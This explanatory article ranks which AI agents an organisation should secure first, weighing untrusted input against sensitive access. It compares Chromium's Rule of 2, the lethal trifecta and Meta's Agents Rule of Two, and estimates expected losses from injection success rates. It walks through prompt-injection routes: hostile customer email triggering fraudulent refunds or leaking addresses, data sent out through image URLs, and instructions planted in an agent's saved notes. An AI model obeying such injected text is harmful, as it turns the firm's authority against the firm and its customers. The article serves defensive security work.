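# Prioritising the security of AI agents by untrusted input and sensitive access

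## How an AI agent can be turned against its owner

Prioritising AI agents by untrusted input and sensitive access is a way for an organisation to decide which of its agents to secure first. An AI agent here is a system in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. These tools are functions such as reading a mailbox, querying a database, running code or sending a message. The organisation checks whether each agent reads content that an attacker could have written, and whether it holds data or tools whose misuse would do serious harm. Agents that meet both conditions take priority.

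Agents can be turned against their owners because of how they work, which this section illustrates with a hypothetical firm. The firm runs a support agent that reads customers' email, opens customer records and issues refunds. It also runs a public website bot that answers questions and has no access to private data, a payroll agent that reads only internal databases, and a formatter that tidies internal release notes.

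### One run of the support agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, uses a working definition close to the one above. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives a more precise definition by separating agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of steps in code and the model fills in parts of them, while in an agent the model picks the next step itself. This matters for security because a reviewer can read a workflow's code to see which sequences of steps it allows, but an agent's next action depends on what the model has just read. Anthropic names customer support as a natural use for agents, with tools that pull customer data and issue refunds.

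Engineers call the underlying mechanism the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop would drive the support agent. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

1. The firm's software assembles a prompt, which is the text the model works from. It contains the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the task: deal with the next message in the support mailbox.
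2. The software converts the prompt into tokens (whole numbers, each standing for a word or a piece of one) and sends them to the model. The model produces more tokens, which translate back into either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the mailbox tool.
3. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the tool and appends the customer's email to the prompt.
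4. The harness sends the longer prompt back. The model now requests the record for the order number in the email, and the harness fetches the record and appends that too.
5. The model requests a refund of £30. The payment system pays it, and the confirmation joins the prompt.
6. The model requests a reply to the customer. Once the harness has sent it, the model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the run ends.

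The model only produces text, and the harness acts on that text in the mailbox and the payment system, using the firm's credentials. Bolin explains that each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the text grows until the harness has to compress it. By the last pass, the firm's instructions, a stranger's email and a customer's home address are all in the same prompt. This run took four tool calls, but Bolin says a coding agent might make hundreds in a single turn.

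### Why an email can work as an instruction

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a programmer writes a web form that looks up customers by name and pastes the name straight into the database command, an attacker can type part of a command into the name box and the database will execute it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old and has a proper fix. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the name separately, so the database can never treat the name as a command.

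A language model only predicts the next token from a run of tokens, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote as a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Whether text came from the firm or from a stranger makes no inherent difference to how the model processes it.

Developers label the text in an initial prompt by role. Bolin lists four roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority), and some developers train their models to give the higher roles more weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much such labels affect a model's internal activations. They trained simple classifiers on the activations from identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifiers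 on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own working notes. On average, the classifiers put the probability that the notes were the model's own reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as a user's text. These results depended almost entirely on the wording of the notes. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and for other roles, which means that text phrased like a user's request can register as one even when it comes from a web page.

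Labels and separators are still worth having, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Prompt injection exploits this. Someone supplies text to a model, and the model follows it as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text, as a visitor to the firm's public bot might, and indirect when the text is in content the agent retrieves. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him, and the system follows the line instead of assessing it.

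A harmless injection against the support agent could begin with a man emailing to ask about delivery times. Further down, he asks whatever software handles the message to end its reply with two lines of verse about autumn. The harness appends the whole email to the prompt. If the reply ends with the verse, someone with no password and no role at the firm has changed what its agent does. The email needs no special format. Microsoft (2025) points out that a plain text file can carry an indirect injection, as can images and audio if the model accepts them.

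Microsoft also cautions that text is included in a prompt to influence the output, and that most of this influence is wanted. The kettle email, for example, should lead the agent to look up an order and pay a refund. An injection becomes a security problem because of its effect, usually that private data reaches the attacker or the agent takes an action its user did not intend. A refund to someone who bought nothing would be such an action, while two lines of verse would be harmless in both respects. Filtering is hard partly because an honest customer and a thief may both send the support agent a request for money.

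Prompt injection existed before agents. In a chatbot with no tools, the damage is mostly limited to what appears on the screen, but an agent's harness turns the model's output into actions such as payments and messages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from their language models.

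### Untrusted input and sensitive access

Untrusted input is any content reaching the model that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. It includes customer email and attachments, web pages, CVs, documents shared by a supplier, files in a public code repository and results returned by a third party's tool. Customer email is untrusted even though nearly all of the firm's customers are honest, because a dishonest person can write to the same address. The payroll agent's tables and the formatter's release notes are not untrusted input as long as only the firm's own staff can edit them.

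Sensitive access means access to private data, such as customer records, salaries, unreleased source code and passwords, or to tools whose misuse would do serious harm. These include tools that pay out money, run commands on a server, delete files or send messages in the firm's name. Even sending messages can do serious harm. Microsoft notes that an attacker could steer an agent with an employee's email account into sending colleagues emails with fraudulent links. These emails would pass the standard checks for forged senders because they really would come from that account. An agent that can only read data can also do harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that reading sensitive data may leave a system unchanged, but a disclosure cannot always be undone.

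An agent can have access that doesn't appear on its list of tools. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials and network connections that an agent gets from the computer it runs on. If that computer holds keys to the firm's cloud storage, any command the agent runs can use them, even if its designers didn't intend it to access that storage.

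### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

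Every component had worked as designed. The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not keep its own authority separate from the user's. Hardy wrote that it "serves two masters". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The support agent fits this description closely, because it uses the firm's authority to pay refunds when the sender of an email requests them.

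Hardy's solution does not carry over to language models. He proposed the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for his output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there. This works because the compiler writes its statistics and its debugging output in separate operations, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model draws on everything in its prompt at once, so a programmer cannot separate its operations in this way. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot expect to remove the flaw.

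He also cites a rule from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely about prompt injection, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the support agent's refund tool as soon as the agent opened an email, which would be safe but would prevent it from doing the job the firm wanted it for.

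### Limiting the damage

A firm that cannot stop its agent from being tricked can still limit what the agent can do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do if an attacker controlled it. David C's test for this is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. Suppose the support agent's refund tool pays up to £500 a call, with no limit on the number of calls, and its record tool opens any of 80,000 customer files. The blast radius is then the whole customer database, plus whatever money can be taken from the payment account before somebody notices.

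OpenAI splits the idea into three parts. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the firm's controls in force. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can cause before another independent decision. In OpenAI's example, which is close to the support agent, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the records it has already read might still leave by another permitted route.

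The oldest way to limit the damage a compromised agent can do is least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. The support agent, for example, could have a record tool that opens only the file of the customer whose email it is handling, with the harness matching the email to the file, and a refund tool that pays no more than the price of the order. Microsoft's guidance for developers also recommends granting a privilege when the agent needs it and withdrawing it after each use.

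Firms often fall short of this. Goel describes agents that have more capability than their purpose requires, partly because the available tools are coarse. A coding agent whose job is to review files may get a full command line, which can do far more than open files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes a deeper difficulty. An administrator can set a conventional program's permissions in advance because its job is fixed, but an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change as the work goes on, so the minimum permissions it needs are hard to specify beforehand. Even if a firm limits permissions carefully, a support agent will still need to be able to issue refunds to do its job.

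Microsoft divides defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, while deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Standing instructions to ignore commands found in email are probabilistic, as are classifiers trained on known attacks and Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, which sets outside text apart by putting markers around it, inserting a special character between its words or encoding it. A deterministic defence is a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

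"The agent will not refund more than £50" could describe either an instruction in the prompt or a limit enforced by the payment system. An attacker who steers the model may get it to ignore the instruction, but the payment system's limit is deterministic and doesn't depend on the model. It would still let through a fraudulent refund of £49. After Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported that an injection could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft used a deterministic control to block that method of getting data out. The block works even when the injection goes unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends layering deterministic controls with safeguards that depend on a model, because deterministic controls alone may limit an agent's usefulness too much.

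### Many agents and few engineers

No control of either kind reliably makes a model ignore injected instructions. Microsoft describes the deterministic detection of indirect injection as an open research problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's persistence, but Microsoft advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed.

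Protection therefore has to come from work on each agent's surroundings. Somebody has to trace what the agent reads, find out what its tools and credentials can reach, narrow that access, build limits into the systems it connects to and test that the limits hold. Suppose the invented firm has sixty agents, built by different departments, and three security engineers. If each agent takes one engineer two weeks, the team needs forty weeks to cover them all, and by then some of the agents secured early on will have acquired new tools. The last agent waits most of a year, so the firm would much rather leave the release-notes formatter until last than the support agent.

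## The classes and the rules that define them

With sixty agents and three engineers, the firm needs a way of sorting agents that takes minutes for each one. Two yes-or-no questions are enough for a first sort:

1. Could anyone outside the firm's control have written or altered any of the content that reaches the model?
2. Does the agent have access to private data, or to tools whose misuse would do serious harm?

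An agent has untrusted input if the answer to the content question is yes, and sensitive access if the answer to either the data or the tools question is yes. Combined agents have both properties, input-only agents have only untrusted input, access-only agents have only sensitive access, and a fourth class has neither. The hypothetical firm has an agent in each class.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Class |
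|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Yes: customers' email | Yes: customer records and refunds | Combined |
| Public question-answering bot | Yes: visitors' questions | No | Input-only |
| Payroll agent | No: internal databases only | Yes: salaries | Access-only |
| Release-notes formatter | No: staff write the notes | No | Neither |

Both questions are about what could happen, so the refund tool is sensitive even if every refund so far has been correct. The answers depend on how the firm built the agent, so they stay the same whether or not anyone has attacked it.

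*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* supports a similar pair of questions. Its list of risk drivers gives most weight to what a system can do outside the chat window, and also includes untrusted content in the prompt. It recommends treating a deployment that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data as high risk unless it has strong controls on provenance, isolation and authorisation.

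The best-known published rules have three conditions each, and a combined agent can still satisfy some of them. The oldest comes from web browsers.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, added the Rule of 2 to its security guidance in 2019, according to Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*. The rule applies to code that handles data from strangers, which is almost everything a browser does. Such code should have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* defines them as follows.

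- Untrustworthy inputs have a complicated format, come from an untrustworthy source, or both. Any computer on the internet is an untrustworthy source until there is good evidence of who runs it.
- An unsafe implementation language is one without memory safety, such as C or C++. A mistake in these languages can let a program write outside the memory it has set aside for some data, and an attacker who supplies that data may be able to take over the program. Languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent this.
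- High privilege is relative. An operating system's kernel has more of it than almost anything else, but a program running under a person's account also has high privilege because it can do whatever that person can. A sandboxed process, which has lost many of its permissions, has low privilege.

Memory errors are the main concern. Chromium cites a Microsoft researcher's figure that they account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes through security updates each year. In March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public Critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

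A memory error does much less damage when one of the properties is missing. If the code runs in a sandbox, an attacker who takes it over gains little. If the code only reads files that verifiably come from Google, a stranger cannot trigger the error. When all three properties are present, a stranger can use a file to take over a program that has free access to the user's accounts.

Chromium's security team will generally not approve a new feature that has all three. The developer can rewrite the code in a memory-safe language, move it into a sandbox, or use cryptography to prove that the input comes from a company Chromium trusts. The developer can also convert the input into a simpler format. For example, PNG is a complicated format whose C decoder has had memory errors, so a sandboxed process can decode the picture into a plain grid of pixels and pass that to the privileged process. A malicious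 picture might take over the sandboxed process, but the privileged one only reads a format simple enough to handle safely.

The rule has exceptions. Chromium's developers trust a few heavily tested components with hostile input, including a library for matching patterns in text. Some older code breaks the rule. On Windows, Chromium's network process consists of C++ code that handles data from anyone on the internet, and it has no sandbox by default, a combination they call "the doom zone". The developers acknowledge that the rule stops them from shipping some features. They prioritise preventing new violations and reduce the old ones over time.

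Chromium's developers can often control only two of the properties. The slides for LeadDev's *What Your Browser Can Teach You…* (2024) explain that the unsafe language is "a given" because the browser's codebase is in C++, so developers must separate untrustworthy inputs from high privilege.

The same reasoning leads to the two questions about agents. In an agent, the language model takes the place of the C++ code as the component that hostile input can subvert. Chromium can rewrite a component in Rust, but a firm has no injection-proof model to switch to, so it can only control what the agent reads and what it can access. A combined agent is equivalent to code in the doom zone.

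### The lethal trifecta

Willison arrived at a similar rule independently. He published it on 16 June 2025, and Willison credits Alex Russell with pointing out the resemblance to Chromium's rule that August. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
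- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data.

Each condition makes one step of a data theft possible. The attacker's instruction arrives in the untrusted content, and the agent uses its access to fetch the private data and sends it out through the external channel. If any one condition is missing, this theft fails.

The support agent meets all three. A customer could email it instructions to open someone else's record and paste that person's home address into its reply. This attack needs only the agent's ordinary tools for reading records and answering email, so removing the refund tool would not prevent it.

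An agent may meet the external communication condition even if it has no tool for sending messages. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen information, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. One tool can meet several conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for AI agents, which could read public issues that anyone could file, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

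The trifecta leaves out some agents that can do harm. Suppose the firm built a different refund agent that reads claims from a web form and pays them, but can't access customer records or send messages. It falls outside the trifecta because it holds no private data, yet an injected claim could still make it pay a thief repeatedly.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls this its one problem and says that agents with tools face other risks that are "even nastier". A paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive at Google names the two kinds of harm "rogue actions", which are unintended, harmful or against policy, and "sensitive data disclosure". Willison (2025), in his review of the paper, *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, says that disclosure was the prompt injection risk he had seen demonstrated most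 often, which helps explain why his rule concentrates on it.

Some later writers use the name more loosely. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents, applies it to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device, and attributes the analysis to Microsoft. In this version, the third condition is the ability to communicate with external services and act on them, so the possible consequences include installing software and changing system settings. This version would still miss the web-form refund agent, which has no private data. The Frontier Model Forum keeps Willison's original conditions. It describes a ban on combining all three as a proposed measure that may suit higher-risk uses, and cautions that such limits can make an agent less useful.

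A stricter principle does cover the refund agent. Willison quotes it from a paper on design patterns for securing agents: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its designers must make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. The principle has only two parts, untrusted input and consequential action, and it applies to a fraudulent refund as much as to a leaked address. It nearly amounts to a rule that a firm should never build a combined agent without constraining what the untrusted input can trigger.

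### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Four months after the trifecta, Meta published a rule that covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits both Chromium and Willison as inspirations. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, it states, an agent must satisfy no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
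- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the prompt, for example by overwriting a file or paying a refund. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps adding to the same prompt, also called its context window. The limit applies to the whole session because an email the agent reads at the start can still influence what it does twenty steps later.

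If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Under this rule, the support agent may pay refunds and send replies only with such a check.

Willison welcomed the addition of changing state because it covers the harmful actions his trifecta missed. The web-form refund agent, for example, reads strangers' claims (A), has access to the payment system (B) and moves money (C), so under Meta's rule it needs supervision even though it holds no private data.

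Meta's three properties only partly match Chromium's. None of them covers the unsafe language. Meta instead assumes that attackers can hijack any current model, which is why its rule begins with a condition about future research. Meta also splits what Chromium calls high privilege into B, roughly what the agent can reach, and C, what it can do.

This division makes Meta's rule more permissive than the two questions. Suppose the firm builds a case summariser that reads the same customer email and records as the support agent but only displays a plain-text summary to staff. Both are combined agents because they have untrusted input and sensitive access. The support agent has A, B and C, so it breaks the rule if it runs unsupervised, while the summariser satisfies the rule because it has only A and B. The summary has to be plain text because one that could load images from the web could also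 send data out.

### The three permitted pairs

The case summariser is an example of A with B. An injected email can still hijack the model, but the attacker has no channel for collecting the data and no tool for moving money. The attacker can still influence the person who reads the summary. If the email makes the summariser report that a manager has already approved a £400 refund, a member of staff may pay it. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that its rule does not address. Here the consequence depends on what the reader can do, and a clerk who can issue refunds can do much of what the support agent could.

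The payroll agent would have B and C if it submitted the monthly payments as well as reading the salaries. No outsider can hijack it as long as the firm actually controls every source it reads. If new employees' bank details came from a form open to job applicants, an attacker could put text in the form and the agent would have all three properties. Even without an attacker, the agent might misread a column and underpay a whole department. Meta lists agent mistakes among the risks the rule does not cover.

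The remaining pair, A with C, caused a dispute. The firm's public bot belongs here, since it reads strangers' questions and sends answers outside the firm. Meta illustrated its rule with three overlapping circles and originally labelled the area where any two overlapped "safe". Willison first praised the rule, but then added to his post that untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even when the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. He also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of a rule about choosing two.

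Willison quotes a reply from Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, on the discussion site Hacker News. Ayzenberg explained that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one cut off from the systems a company runs its business on.

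Willison reports that Meta changed the label on the diagram's overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk" but kept "danger" at the centre, where all three circles meet. The wording of the three properties stayed the same.

Ayzenberg's answer covers the worst cases. A tool that can wipe a production database gives an agent access to a system that matters, so the agent has B and the rule applies in full. The remaining difficulty is deciding which systems matter. If an injection made the public bot insult visitors or promise them free delivery, the firm could face complaints and perhaps a legal claim, even though the bot had touched no private data or critical system. Willison's objection still holds for such harm, and "lower risk" describes such a bot more accurately than "safe".

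With B as broad as Ayzenberg intends, it is nearly the same as sensitive access, and the two schemes fit together.

| Class under the two questions | Agent cannot change state or communicate externally | Agent can change state or communicate externally (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No properties: satisfies the rule | C: satisfies the rule |
| Input-only | A: satisfies the rule | A and C: satisfies the rule |
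| Access-only | B: satisfies the rule | B and C: satisfies the rule |
| Combined | A and B: satisfies the rule | A, B and C: needs supervision |

Every agent that breaks the Rule of Two is therefore a combined agent, but some combined agents satisfy the rule. The mismatch would be worse if B covered only private data. The web-form refund agent would then have only A and C and would pass, although it is a combined agent that could lose the firm a great deal of money.

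Few useful agents lack C, since most exist to send or change something. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent with C to have untrusted input or sensitive access, but not both, and these are the two properties the questions cover. The questions are stricter than the rule only for agents like the summariser. That caution has some justification, because proving that an agent has no external channel means checking every image, link and web request it could produce, and there is no time for that when sorting sixty agents quickly.

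### Unclear boundaries and stated limits

The rule can be hard to apply. One security commentator, in notes on Meta's post also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, saw a big problem in its example of an email assistant. Spam counts as untrusted data and private messages as sensitive data, but both arrive in the same inbox. The support agent's mailbox has the same problem. Customers email it about their addresses and payments, and a thief can email it too, so the mailbox alone gives the agent both A and B.

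The commentator also asked whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state, which would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. Suppose the support agent saves notes about each case. A malicious email on Monday could put an instruction into the notes, and the agent could read that instruction on Tuesday in a new session with a fresh context window. In a passage that Willison singles out as excellent, Díaz, Kern and Olive warn that malicious data stored in an agent's memory could influence later, unrelated interactions. A firm that counts properties by session should therefore treat saved notes as untrusted input if the agent had read any untrusted input in the session in which it wrote them.

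Meta sets out several further limits of its own:

- Satisfying the rule does not protect against other threats common to agents. Meta's list includes spam, help that an agent gives to attackers, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and excessive privileges, along with the agent mistakes that could affect payroll.
- A design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.
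- The rule supplements established principles such as least privilege and does not replace them. Where the failure of a single layer is likely, Meta considers several layers of defence critical for the highest-risk cases.

The payroll agent shows why least privilege still matters. It satisfies the rule with B and C whether it can read one department's salaries or the whole company's, and whether or not its account can also delete the tables. Two agents with the same properties can therefore differ enormously in the damage they could do.

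These limits also qualify Meta's claim in its post that following the framework means the severity of security risks is "deterministically reduced". The claim is accurate when ordinary software ensures that the agent lacks the missing property. If the case summariser's harness has no tool for sending or writing anything, and the staff screen shows only plain text, an injected email can't give the agent a way to do either. An agent whose only barrier is an instruction in its prompt still has property C. Meta's examples also count some agents as lacking C when a person confirms each action, but this protects against attacks only if the person reads what they are approving.

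Willison nonetheless called the rule the best practical advice available for building secure agents while there is no reliable defence against injection, and he did not withdraw that judgement when he added his objection.

Meta expects the rule to fit some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For now it prefers conventional software limits and human approval, but it is also researching "oversight agents" that could supervise instead. If an oversight agent relied on a language model, its approval would be a probabilistic defence, and an attacker might be able to deceive both it and the agent it supervised.

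## Why untrusted input and sensitive access together come first

A prompt injection damages a firm only if four conditions all hold: hostile text reaches the model, the model follows it, the agent has data or tools worth abusing, and the harm takes effect outside the agent.

Meta uses a similar chain to justify its Agents Rule of Two. In its example, an Email-Bot summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The bot's developers could break the chain by letting it read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. They could also run it in a test environment that holds no sensitive data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Any one of these changes would stop the theft, and none relies on the model detecting the attack.

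The two questions used to classify agents are whether hostile text can reach the agent and whether the agent has anything an attacker could abuse. A firm can control these two stages of an attack most directly. The final stage, where the attack does its damage, is hard to block because an attacker often has several routes. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agents, scores these routes for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device. A sandbox cut the likelihood of success to low for commands that contact the network, but the likelihood stayed high for messages and for markup that an app renders, because both operate outside the sandbox.

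### Expected loss

A short formula turns the chain into a figure for comparing agents:

expected loss = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × D

Here n is the number of hostile items reaching the agent in a year, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and D is the damage a success does. An item succeeds if the model follows it and no control stops the harm. Each item fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Multiplying this by D gives the average yearly loss over many years in the same conditions.

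The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the failure of one email does not change the odds for the next. It also counts at most one loss a year, however many attempts succeed.

The figures below are invented, and p is 0.02 for every agent. The two internal agents each get one hostile item a year, to allow for one getting into a source the firm believes it controls.

| Agent | Class | n | D | Chance of a loss | Expected loss a year |
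|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Combined | 50 | $1,000,000 | 64% | about $636,000 |
| Public bot | Input-only | 50 | $5,000 | 64% | about $3,200 |
| Payroll agent | Access-only | 1 | $1,000,000 | 2% | $20,000 |
| Release-notes formatter | Neither | 1 | $5,000 | 2% | $100 |

In this example, untrusted input makes a loss about 32 times as likely, and sensitive access makes it 200 times as large. The support agent has both, so its expected loss is about 6,400 times the formatter's. The factors multiply because an attacker can do damage only by getting in and finding something to abuse. Letting the payroll agent read as much hostile email as the support agent does would add about $616,000 to its expected loss, while the same change to the formatter would add about $3,100.

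A checklist that gave each agent one point per property would put the support agent one point ahead of the payroll agent and the payroll agent one point ahead of the formatter, wrongly treating the two gaps as equal.

The same malicious email can do more harm to one agent than to another, depending on what each agent can do. *MATRA* compares an injected instruction to injected code, which runs with whatever capabilities the host process has. Microsoft's commercial security product, Defender, uses a comparable ranking. It identifies agents at elevated risk of indirect injection based on what their tools can do and how much harm misusing those tools could cause.

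The example gives no general order for the two middle classes. The payroll agent ranks above the public bot only because of the damage figures, and the bot would rank higher if a successful attack on it cost more than about $31,500.

Allowing several losses a year would widen the gap between the support agent's expected loss and the payroll agent's. If every successful email cost another $1,000,000, the support agent's expected loss would be n × p × D, or $1,000,000, while the payroll agent's would stay at $20,000. Repeated losses are realistic for fraudulent refunds, but a thief who has copied the whole customer database gains little by copying it again.

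### Why a low success rate gives little comfort

With p at 0.02, 49 out of 50 hostile emails fail on average. An attacker still has a better than even chance of at least one success after 35 emails, and each email costs almost nothing to send. If the firm switches to a model that is ten times harder to fool, p falls to 0.002, and fifty emails have a 9.5% chance of causing a loss, down from 64%. But if the attacker sends 500, the chance goes back up to 63%.

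Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web application security. If each of fifty hostile emails has a 5% chance of getting past such a product, and the model follows whatever gets through, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 92%.

Besides giving attackers more chances, retrying can help them improve their attack. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, a successful indirect injection requires the attacker to refine it repeatedly based on the responses they observe. The support agent provides these responses by replying to each email. An outsider who slipped text into a payroll table probably wouldn't see what the payroll agent did with it.

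Better models reduce every agent's expected loss, but the support agent still comes first because the number of attempts matters more in relative terms as models improve. At a p of 0.5, a single hostile item succeeds half the time, so the support agent's expected loss is only twice the payroll agent's. At 0.02 it is 32 times as large, and as p approaches zero the ratio approaches 50, because the support agent receives 50 times as many hostile items.

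If p were zero, all four losses would disappear and the ranking would serve no purpose. Some recent results come close. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser test scenarios. But in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. A rate that low should change how much a firm worries, but the firm still has reason to rank its agents.

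### Correlated attempts

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the formula. Fifty emails to the support agent all go through the same model, standing instructions and controls. If one email fails because the model is good at spotting a certain trick, another email that uses it will probably fail too.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 2% chance that the agent has a flaw every hostile email can exploit, and a 98% chance that it has no flaw. Each email still has a 2% chance of success, but the fifty now succeed or fail together. The support agent's expected loss drops from $636,000 to $20,000, the same as the payroll agent's. In a milder case, there is a 10% chance of a flaw that gives each email a 20% chance of success. Each email's overall chance of success is again 2%, and the expected loss is about $100,000.

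We can use published test results to check how far real attempts depart from independence. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older results. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against web agents, ran up to 64 attempts per task, starting with a fixed injection and then adapting it. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

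| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2.05% | up to 64 | 30.7% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.49% | up to 64 | 65.2% | 27% |

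In the Gray Swan results, retrying helped attackers less than it would have if the attempts had been independent, and for Opus 4.5 this gap was much larger at 100 attempts than at ten. Even so, attackers were about ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 with fifteen attempts as with one.

GPT-5.5 shows the opposite effect. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* could revise an injection in response to the agent's behaviour, so later attempts were better than earlier ones. Attacks succeeded more often than the formula predicts against six of the seven models in the benchmark, and less often only against Sonnet 5. The formula can overestimate the risk when the same strengths in a model block many attempts, and underestimate it when the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

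Attackers also differ in skill, so a single value of p leaves out a lot of variation. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which teams tried to get injections past several defences. The teams that eventually beat a text classifier needed 89 submissions on average before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been close to the average. The much larger spread suggests that chances differed widely between teams and levels of the challenge.

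Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a similar effect with AI attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The researchers gave the attackers harmless goals, such as an unrelated tool call, and switched off the defences outside the model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts per scenario. When Argon was also the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. The firm's p may therefore rise as attackers get better models, even if its agents don't change.

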